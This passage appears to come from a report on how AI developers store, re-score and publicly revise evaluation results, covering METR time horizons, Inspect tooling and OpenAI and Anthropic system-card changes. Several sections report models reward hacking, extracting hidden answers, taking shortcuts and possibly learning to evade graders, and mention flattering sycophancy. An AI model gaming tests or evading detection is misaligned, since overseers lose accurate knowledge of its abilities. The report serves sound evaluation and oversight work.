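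Lawmakers can also make it safer for developers to report problems. Signatories to the European Commission's code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar rule for scoring corrections would remove one reason not to disclose them, although it wouldn't keep the transcripts out of court. The code also warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of it. Transcripts may likewise be lost before anyone notices a grading error. The engineer could re-score the test only because someone had saved the transcripts before anyone knew they would matter.

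The objection is most convincing when developers can decide how much to write down. Under the American redaction rules, a developer that puts less in its documents has less to keep. A fixed list of records, with a penalty for missing ones, would remove that choice, and New York's original text came fairly close to doing this. So the objection is a better argument for a fixed minimum than for no retention duty. A fixed minimum could still discourage developers from running tests they expect to go badly. It is too early to know how large that effect would be, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two have not yet taken effect.

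## Scoring stored transcripts again

Re-scoring holds the model's behavior fixed, so when the engineer corrected the quotation-mark fault, the whole change in the result came from the scorer. Re-scoring is also quick enough that a developer can try ten scorers in a day. This makes it easy to fix an honest mistake, but also to choose the scorer that gives the result the developer wants.

### Faults that a new scorer can repair

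OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators describes several ways a score can be misleading and advises evaluators to check a sample of attempts for them every time they run a test. Its examples of broken tasks include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, unreliable services and code repositories whose history contains the solution. Re-scoring can fully correct some faults, but for others it can only exclude the bad score from the results.

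| Fault | What re-scoring can do | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the scorer, or a wrong answer key | Replace every verdict that the fault affected | Usually nothing, unless the fault influenced the attempt itself |
| A task that nobody could solve | Drop the task or report it separately | How the model would have done on a working version |
| Reward hacking | Withdraw the success | Whether the model could have solved the task honestly |
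| A refusal counted as inability | Label the attempt as refused | Whether the model had the skill |
| A weak grader | Replace its verdicts with better ones | Mistakes that both graders make |

A scoring bug can affect the attempt itself if the harness shows the model whether each answer was right. If the harness rejects a correct answer, the model may use the rest of its budget looking for another one. Re-scoring can credit the original answer, but the bug still shaped everything the model did afterwards.

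### A procedure for re-scoring

1. Freeze the transcripts. Make a read-only copy of all of them, including crashed and excluded attempts, and timestamp its hash.
2. Write down the new rule and the reason for it before anyone computes its effect on the headline score.
3. Apply the rule to every model in the comparison.
4. Have people check a sample of the new verdicts by hand.
5. Keep both sets of scores, with the version of each scorer.
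6. Report every changed verdict and the reason for the change.

A programmer needs transcripts to test a scorer on while writing it. These can come from practice runs or from a small random sample of the archive that the programmer then leaves out of the hand check.

Skipping the third step can create a false difference between two sets of results. Qin and Tong showed a similar effect on a separate dataset of 217 rows by changing one scoring rule while keeping the predictions fixed. The original rule treated a certain type of prediction differently on the two sides of a comparison and produced an effect of about −40 percentage points. When they treated both sides alike, by either of two methods, the effect was zero. A developer would make the same mistake if it removed the shortcuts from its new model's results but not from its old model's. If both models had solved 60 of the 200 tasks, 12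 of them by shortcuts, the new model would appear less dangerous because it would score 24% and the old one 30%.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests several places to look during the hand check, including tasks whose verdict varied between repeated attempts, attempts that ran out of tokens, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Its authors come from the British and American institutes, METR and several other organisations, and their advice summarises current practice rather than the results of an experiment comparing methods.

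Looking in likely places is good for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are, which requires a random sample. If the 140 failures in the invented test included the ten mistakes that would bring the score up to the threshold, a reviewer who read 20 failures chosen at random would miss all ten about 20% of the time. A reviewer who read 50 would miss them all only about 1% of the time. (Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a mistake on seeing it.)

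### Comparing the old and new verdicts

Suppose the developer corrects the scorer so that it accepts the secret string in quotation marks and rejects successes that relied on the leftover file. The developer then compares the old and new scorers task by task.

| | New scorer: success | New scorer: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer: success | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Old scorer: failure | 15 | 125 | 140 |
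| Total | 63 | 137 | 200 |

The success rate rose only from 30% to 31.5%, although 27 verdicts changed. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the old scorer was almost right. The 27 attempts whose verdicts changed are also the most useful for people to read, since one of the two scorers must be wrong about each of them.

For these 200 attempts the change of 1.5 points is exact, because both scorers read the same transcripts. Uncertainty comes in when the developer wants to know how the scorers would compare on other tasks of the same kind. If b and c are the numbers of verdicts that changed in each direction, and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

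√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 12, c = 15 and n = 200, this is about 2.6 percentage points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give about 4.6 points, because that calculation doesn't account for the scorers' agreement on the other 173 tasks.

The formula assumes one attempt per task. With several attempts, the developer should first average the results within each task, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

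### Re-scoring and editing in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes an option in Inspect to run tasks and save the transcripts without scoring them. A developer that uses this option can finish and register its scorer before any scores exist that could influence the scorer's design.

A second command scores a stored log with either the original scorer or a new one. By default, it keeps the old scores alongside the new ones and saves the result to a new file with "-scored" added to the name. The user can instead replace the old scores, overwrite the original file, or do both. Doing both erases the earlier scores unless there is another copy.

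An appended scorer uses its own metrics, not the ones from the original run, so its headline number may differ from the original because of the averaging method as well as the verdicts. Comparing the verdicts task by task avoids this confusion. The same guide shows how to run four grader models over one log and save a file for each, which is a quick way to see how much a result depends on the grader.

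The UK AI Security Institute warns that its *inspect score* command runs code named in the log, so users should run it only on logs they trust. Supplying a different scorer stops Inspect from importing the original task's code, but the command still uses the models named in the log unless the user overrides them. An outsider who re-scores a developer's log should therefore choose the grader model explicitly and work on an isolated computer.

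Inspect has an editing function for individual corrections. The user enters the new value and can add an explanation, a name and a reason. In the UK AI Security Institute's guide, the example reason is a bug in the model grader. Inspect keeps the earlier values, adds the edit to the attempt's list of events and recomputes the totals. A user who is making many edits can switch off the recomputing and do it once at the end, but if they forget, the published totals won't match the verdicts.

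If a bug affected 300 verdicts, running a corrected scorer is better than editing each verdict by hand. Other people can run the same scorer on the same transcripts and check that the verdicts match, whereas each manual edit depends on the judgment of the person who made it. Manual edits are better for the few cases that a program can't decide.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. A six-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for six hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

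To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the verdicts, so a few changed verdicts on long tasks can change h substantially.

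METR looks for reward hacking before it publishes an estimate. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, according to METR's page on time horizons. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide any changes to their scores. For GPT-5.4, which METR added to the page on April 10, 2026, this review accounts for the drop in the estimated time horizon that OpenAI reports, from roughly 13 hours to about 6. If the slope β of the logistic curve were 1, that drop would lower the predicted chance of success on a 12-hour task from 52% to 33%.

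The 6-hour figure is the better estimate of what the model had shown it could do without shortcuts. It may still be too low, because an attempt that ended in a shortcut provides little evidence about whether the model could have solved the task legitimately. The 13-hour figure is a poor measure of skill, but the gap between the two shows how much the result depended on shortcuts and on the reviewers' decisions about them. Anyone who relied on the automatic scorer alone would have seen only the 13-hour figure. To make this dependence visible, OpenAI wants evaluators to report which successes they disqualified and why.

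METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
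| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. Re-scoring mainly showed that the test could no longer give a reliable estimate. METR now warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

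### When the verdicts stay the same

A time horizon can also change when METR corrects the calculation without changing any verdicts. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a penalty term in its curve fitting that had made all the curves too shallow. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR could recompute every model's horizon because it had kept the results of the attempts.

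The note also shows that it can be hard to guess whether a correction will raise or lower a score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A developer that fixed a scoring bug in the short tasks might therefore see its model's headline score drop and wrongly suspect the fix.

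The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Using only METR's private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap reflects the model's real strength on a few optimisation tasks. METR finds that most reasonable changes to the calculation keep the estimate within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

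The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which measures how fast horizons grow across model generations, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which is a possible source of bias.

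Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

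### The set of answers that defensible rules allow

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one set of attempts. Qin and Tong have a general way of describing this situation. They define the set of answers that a stored record allows:

I_q(D, F) = {q(V(f; D)) : f ∈ F}

D is the stored evidence, F is the family of scoring rules that reviewers consider defensible, and f is one of those rules. V(f; D) is the result of applying f to D, and q is the question to be answered, such as "What is the score?" or "Which model did best?" The formula gives the set of answers to q under every rule in F. If that set contains more than one answer, the answer depends on the choice of rule; otherwise, the stored evidence is enough to answer the question.

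In the invented test, the developer might count all 200 tasks as originally scored (30%), withdraw credit for the 12 shortcuts (24%), drop the 30 broken tasks (35.3%), or do both (28.2%). These four rules give four different scores, but only dropping the broken tasks without withdrawing the shortcuts puts the score above the 35% threshold. If the reviewers decide that dropping the broken tasks is not defensible, only 30% and 24% remain, so the score is below the threshold whichever of the two they choose.

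Qin and Tong applied the method to the stored AgentDojo results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model, so lower is better. A suite is a group of tasks in one setting, such as banking or travel.

| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule, attacks pooled | Accepted | 1.113 | 20.827 | 27.186 |
| All runs pooled | Accepted | 1.113 | 14.120 | 27.186 |
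| Average of the common suites | Disputed | 1.473 | 26.731 | 30.665 |
| Conditional on "utility", which concerns the user's own task | Disputed | 1.316 | 32.000 | 19.745 |
| Worst suite only | Disputed | 3.810 | 66.667 | 57.143 |

Claude 3.5 comes first under all five rules. Gemini 2.0 comes second under both accepted rules, but GPT-4o-mini places ahead of it under two of the disputed rules. The record therefore supports the claim that Claude did best, whichever of these rules a reader prefers, but supports the full ranking only for readers who reject the disputed rules. The two accepted rules also give different scores for Gemini, so a claim about its exact score has to name the rule.

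Adding rules to the family can enlarge the set of answers but never shrink it, so someone who wanted to cast doubt on a result could keep adding odd rules until one reversed it. On BEIR, a test of search systems, two of three pairwise comparisons held under five scoring rules, but none held under a wider, exploratory set of 25. Qin and Tong require each rule to address the same claim and to state how it handles missing results, ties and averaging. They exclude broken scorers because their verdicts are mistakes, not legitimate readings of the evidence.

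Even with the formula, people still have to decide which scoring rules to include. AgentDojo may also be an unusually clear-cut case, since Qin and Tong chose it deliberately. In all three randomly drawn evaluations that they could analyse, the winner itself depended on the scoring rule.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A bug in a scoring program usually affects a recognisable group of transcripts. A model grader's mistakes are more scattered, and the developer may never find them all. But a developer that knows how often the grader is wrong can correct the overall rate without correcting each verdict. Epidemiologists use the same method for imperfect medical tests.

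Suppose a grader reads 1,000 conversations and flags 80 of them, or 8%, as giving harmful help. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful conversations. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones. The observed rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

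Rearranging this gives the estimated true rate:

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85

About 35 of the 1,000 conversations (3.5%) should be flagged. The grader correctly flags about 32 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 965. Most of its flags are therefore false alarms, although it classifies about 95% of the conversations correctly.

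Suppose the developer replaces this grader with one that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. The new grader would flag about 0.95 × 0.035 + 0.01 × 0.965, or 4.3%, of the same transcripts. The reported rate would almost halve even though the model had not changed. A developer that used the old grader for last year's model and the new one for this year's could therefore announce a safety improvement that came entirely from the change of grader.

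The correction depends on how accurately the grader's error rates are known. If the developer had estimated the specificity from 200 harmless conversations, with ten false alarms, the 95% interval would run from about 92% to 98%. At 92%, false alarms alone would account for all 80 flags and the estimated true rate would be zero, while at 98% the estimated true rate would be 6.8%. When harmful behavior is rare, it makes sense to devote much of the labelling effort to harmless conversations, because small errors in estimating specificity have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to log files lists CJE, a tool that calibrates a grader's accuracy against trusted labels.

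The error rates also have to apply to the model under test, because a grader that works well on one model may miss the same behavior in another. Dubois and colleagues describe a model that scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking tasks. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined important steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They then searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A developer that used this search to compare an old model with a new one might mistake a change in wording for a change in how often the model refuses.

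Model graders can recognise meaning as well as keywords, but the evidence for their accuracy is uneven. Dubois and colleagues report promising results for some signals, such as explicit signs of reward hacking, but note that subtler signs are harder to detect. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small test in which OpenAI's o3 model attempted one task ten times. A model grader marked all ten attempts as reward hacking, in line with METR's earlier finding. This is encouraging evidence that the grader can detect blatant cases, but it does not show how often the grader would wrongly flag honest attempts, because the test included none.

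Sensitivity may also fall as models improve. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and it worries that future models may learn to evade detection. A grader that caught 90% of an older model's shortcuts might catch a much smaller share of a newer model's, and the correction would then understate how often the newer model cheated.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends checking part of an automated reader's output against verdicts people reached independently. One person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether code is valid. The guide suggests using several people for matters of judgment, such as whether an answer is harmful, because their disagreements show how much certainty is possible.

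### Choosing a scorer for its result

A developer can mislead readers even when every correction it makes is legitimate. In the invented test, no longer counting the 12 shortcuts as successes lowers the score to 24%. Accepting the 15 answers in quotation marks raises it to 37.5%, which is above the threshold. Making both corrections gives 31.5%. A developer that looked for mistakes only among the successes would report 24%.

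A one-sided search needn't be deliberate, because people naturally look harder at results that surprise them. Checks for reward hacking also examine mainly successes, so they tend to lower the score, and developers usually want a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities. METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing because METR applied its standard rule and also published the results the other treatments would have given. The simplest way to correct a one-sided search is to check failures as carefully as successes.

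Blinding makes the individual decisions fairer. Reviewers see each transcript without the model's name, the scorers' verdicts or the running total. The developer can also mix in transcripts on which the scorers agreed, so that reviewers don't assume every case is a suspected mistake. Blinding works less well when the model's style is easy to recognise, or when reviewers know which result their employer would prefer.

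An outside adjudicator with access to the full transcripts can help with that second problem by settling cases where reviewers disagree. It also helps if the adjudicator can ask for transcripts that nobody has flagged, because otherwise the developer still controls which mistakes are discussed.

Setting criteria in advance limits a developer's freedom to choose the scorer whose result it prefers. Before anyone computes a new headline score, the developer could promise to adopt the new scorer if it agrees with blinded reviewers on at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen transcripts and makes fewer mistakes than the old one, whatever the effect on the success rate. This protection is weaker once the old score is public, because staff who know that the model is at 30% and the threshold is at 35% can guess which kinds of correction would push it over. A timestamped copy of the criteria at least shows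 that nobody changed them afterwards. If two scorers meet the criteria but put the model on opposite sides of the threshold, the developer should publish both results and explain which one it acted on.

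## Keeping published results fixed and correcting them openly

A developer that corrects its scorer after release has to change a number that people have already read and quoted. A published result is "fixed" if the first version stays available at a stable address and the developer adds later findings as dated revisions. Readers can then find both the best current figure and the one the developer based its release decision on.

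OpenAI has tried using separate documents for these two purposes. In May 2025 it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of results that it would keep updating, and said its system cards covered safety metrics at launch, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The division is sensible, but companies also edit their system cards. A page updated in place also loses its history unless somebody keeps copies.

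### Four kinds of revision

| Kind of revision | What changed | What the old figure is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of an error | The developer found a fault in its scorer, settings or arithmetic | Showing what the developer believed when it released the model |
| Result under a changed test | The tasks, grader or harness | Comparison with other results from the old test |
| Result for a newer checkpoint | The model | Describing the older checkpoint |
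| Change of wording | The text around the number | The number stands, but readers may now understand it differently |

When nobody tells readers that a test has changed, they can wrongly blame the model for a change in its score. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reported that a benchmark company had accused Anthropic of secretly making a model worse after its accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a retest. But the first score came from six tasks and the retest used 30, and results on the six shared tasks had barely changed, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*.

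The model and the test problems can also both change between two published scores. In April 2025 Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI had announced 25%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed in the meantime. Nobody can tell how much of the 15-point gap each change caused without running one of the models on the other set of problems.

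A single word can decide what a safety promise covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On February 10, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new text matched its original promise. A week later it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) describes it as not a frontier model and contains a short analysis of sabotage risk instead of a full report. Anthropic's stated reason was that Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6 in any way relevant to sabotage. Nothing suggests that Anthropic edited the promise to exempt Sonnet 4.6, but readers can consider the question only because Anthropic listed the edit with both wordings.

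### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, then withdrew the post and republished it with different figures. Forlini compared the copies in an internet archive and found that five metrics had changed by early evening. The last column below comes from a later copy of the post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Result | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | September 4 | Later copy |
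|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (recent flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Small changes in a percentage can greatly change a comparison. In the first copy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, hallucinated about three times as often as Astra. By the evening the ratio was nearly five to one, and the next day it was back to three to one. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 doubled from about 10 points to 20 before shrinking again.

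OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It would not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, except that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. (It had earlier blamed a bug in its publishing system and then an internet outage.)

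Noise could explain much of the change in the FrontierMath scores. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 correct to 32, then 34, then 36. The standard error on a test of that size is about 5 percentage points. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one figure with another. The hallucination rates also returned to exactly 4.2% and 12.2%, which suggests that OpenAI went back to its earlier results rather than measuring a third time.

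Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy were less charitable. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that "it's better for their marketing". Picking the best of several runs is known as "benchmaxxing". Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. El País' *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI* explains that these were separate runs, the lower at the maximum reasoning level and the higher at the level below. OpenAI does disclose, at the bottom of the post, that its scores are the maximum at any level.

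But some changes went against OpenAI's interests. On HealthBench Professional, a test of help for doctors, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI had run those tests itself, so it could have left the lower figures. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score also made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

OpenAI's two explanations of that ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote in the later copy, OpenAI calls the 5.5% "an artifact" of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face, and gives 11.5% as the result with fewer limits. The first explanation implies that 11.5% overstates what a customer would get, while the second implies that 5.5% understates it.

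Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved in the final hours before a launch, when the checkpoint, settings and graders are often still changing. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a number. OpenAI's post has footnotes but no change log, and outsiders know about the changes only because an archive happened to copy the page. They can't tell whether OpenAI was fixing mistakes, choosing flattering runs, or doing some of each.

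Most of these scores measure ability, but safety results have the same problem. OpenAI lists the hallucination rate, which concerns misleading claims the model makes about its own abilities, under "Alignment". Another test in that group gives the model a nearly impossible hacking task and plants an easier target, a "honeypot", in the surrounding software, which a well-behaved model leaves alone. OpenAI reports an attack rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 48.2% in the launch post, 55.4% in the main text of the system card and 59.6% in an appendix. Astra's score on the recent-flaws version of ExploitBench also differs, at 39.0% in the post and 31.5% in the card's appendix.

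Even translations of the same post can report different results. The Dutch version of OpenAI's post has rows that are missing from the English one, and gives Opus 5 a score of 93.2% on a science test where the English version gives 93.7%. A company that publishes results in several places should name one of them as authoritative. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* had to choose between a score of 66% given by a founder of the Arc Prize Foundation and 62.7% in the foundation's table, and used the table's figure.

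### The change log in Astra's system card

The system card has a change log, with six entries for September 2026. In the September 22 entry on HealthBench, OpenAI doesn't describe the misconfiguration it corrected or give the old or new figures. The new figures are in the card's table, including Astra's score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. The old score may have been 63.4, which is still in the launch post, but readers can't confirm this from the entry.

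OpenAI handled another change better on the same day. After updating some of its alignment tests, including the honeypot, it left the original results in the main text with a note and put the results of the new versions in the appendix, so the card contains two attack rates for Sol. Readers can see that the test changed and can still compare the older results with each other.

OpenAI removed a chart from the card "to reduce confusion", according to an entry from September 9. The chart compared how often models reason about how a test will grade or monitor them. It may have confused people, but readers who want to judge for themselves now need an old copy of the card. OpenAI could have kept the chart available by moving it to an appendix with a warning.

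Because OpenAI compares Astra with later versions of older models, the card's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may not match those from Sol's launch. OpenAI also warns that its graders, datasets and policies change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Testing Astra and Sol under current conditions is the right approach for someone choosing between them today, because it removes score differences that come only from changes in the test.

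Re-scored results are less useful for someone checking whether OpenAI was right to release Sol, who needs the original figures. Anyone who reads both cards will find two scores for Sol and can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the test. For ExploitBench, OpenAI explains that a new scoring metric and new infrastructure slightly raised the scores, but doesn't say by how much. Printing the original score in brackets beside each new one would show the size of the change.

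### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind revise their cards

Anthropic puts a dated changelog at the front of its cards, usually with the old and new values. On March 6, 2026, it corrected the Opus 4.6 card's scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Better software for detecting cheating had flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them incorrect without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, the software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked, and eight were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

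This is enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so losing three of them lowers the score by 0.24 points, which matches both corrections. Anthropic's entry for Sonnet 4.6, from the same day, is off by one question. The software flagged 11 answers there too, and five were still correct after the rerun, which means a loss of six, but the drop from 82.62% to 82.07% corresponds to seven. The difference is trivial and may have an innocent cause, such as a second small fix. Readers couldn't have noticed it from an entry like OpenAI's for HealthBench.

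The BrowseComp corrections are incomplete because Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. The cards also contain results for other settings, which may still include successes that the new software would reject.

A correction can matter even if no score changes. On June 3, 2026, Anthropic corrected the description of one test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". Since a larger budget can raise a score considerably, a reader who believed the original text would have wrongly compared the result with results from runs limited to 1M tokens.

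Anthropic has also overwritten text that was accurate when published. In June 2026 it changed how certain safeguards in Claude Fable 5 worked, then updated the descriptions throughout the card and disclosed this in the changelog (Anthropic, 2026). A reader who wants to know how the safeguards worked at release has to find an earlier copy of the card.

For Opus 4.6, the original version (Anthropic, 2026), which has no changelog, and the February 10 version each have their own web address. This comes close to keeping the first version fixed, but the changelog added later doesn't link to either one.

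Outsiders also keep copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, stored two versions of the Claude Sonnet 5 card from July 2026 with their times and hashes. It counted 251 changed sentences. Most of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and it found no apparent change to the safety findings. A list of 251 changes is little more useful than no list, because readers could easily miss an important edit among the minor ones.

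Google DeepMind gives readers less information about revisions. The June 27, 2025 version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card has a "last updated" date and a notice that Google may update its cards from time to time, for example to add new evaluations as a model improves. It doesn't list what changed, so readers have to compare it with an earlier copy to find out.

### What a revision notice should contain

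The table compares two actual entries with a notice that the developer of the invented hacking test could publish about the quotation-mark fault.

| Item | OpenAI on HealthBench, September 22, 2026 | Anthropic on BrowseComp, March 6, 2026 | The invented hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | Missing | 83.97% | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| New value | Only in the card's table | 83.73% | 75 of 200 (37.5%) |
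| Cause | "Misconfiguration" | Three cheating cases that the earlier software missed, with no rerun | The scorer rejected answers in quotation marks. 15 verdicts changed, with no rerun |
| Affected models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.6, with a separate entry for Sonnet 4.6 | This model and the previous one, both re-scored with the same program |
| Date | Yes | Yes | The dates of discovery, approval and publication |
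| Approver | Missing | Missing | The head of safety, by name |
| Release decision reopened? | Missing | Missing | Yes, with a link to the outcome |

The missing release decisions are understandable here, because neither HealthBench nor BrowseComp determines whether a model is safe to release, but readers shouldn't have to work that out. One line, such as "No, because this test has no threshold", would tell them, and writing it would make someone at the company consider the question.

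Naming an approver makes one person answerable for the correction. The approver should be someone who gains nothing from a higher or lower score. The correction should give both the date the developer found the error and the date it published the correction, so that readers can see how long the developer knew about the error before making it public.

The developer should issue a full notice for any change to a number, a test condition, a safeguard or a promise, and list cosmetic changes separately. Under this rule, Anthropic's one-word change to its promise would get a notice, but most of the 251 edits to the Sonnet 5 card would not.

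### When a corrected score crosses a risk threshold

The invented developer has already released its model, and the corrected score of 37.5% is above the 35% threshold for extra safeguards. But staff now suspect that some of the 75 successes were shortcuts, and the review will take three weeks. If six or more were shortcuts, the score falls to 34.5% or lower, back under the threshold.

The developer could wait for the review, or it could add the safeguards now and remove them if the review clears the model. Waiting is the riskier choice. If the developer acts now and the review finds 12 shortcuts, the final score is 31.5% and customers have had three weeks of unnecessary restrictions. If it waits and the review finds only five, the score is exactly 35% and the public has gone three more weeks without the promised protection. The developer also wrote the 35% rule before it knew the result.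 If it could delay applying the rule whenever a result might change, it could avoid any threshold by starting another review.

Even with extra safeguards in place, the people who approved the release should reconsider it using the corrected figure and review what other evidence they relied on. If several other tests also showed weak hacking skills, they may reasonably keep the model on sale with the extra safeguards. If the 30% was their main evidence, they may need to restrict or withdraw the model until they have more. In either case, they should publish their decision and the reasons for it. A developer that plans to release a model's weights for anyone to download has more reason to check its scorer first, because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

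Companies can act quickly when they want to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later. It did so because of the model's behavior in use, not a corrected score, but the same steps would work for both.

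The counting rule alone can determine whether a result falls above or below a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%, or 48 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. But OpenAI also counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, so that a model that withholds an answer isn't scored as lacking the knowledge. That adds 16 questions and raises the score to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as above the threshold.

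GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family, scored 79.2% on the same questions, so correcting a single wrong entry in the answer key could raise its score above the threshold. The correction would have little effect, because OpenAI had already decided to treat Sol as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards. A developer that adds safeguards when a score is slightly below the threshold has less to fix if the score turns out to be wrong.

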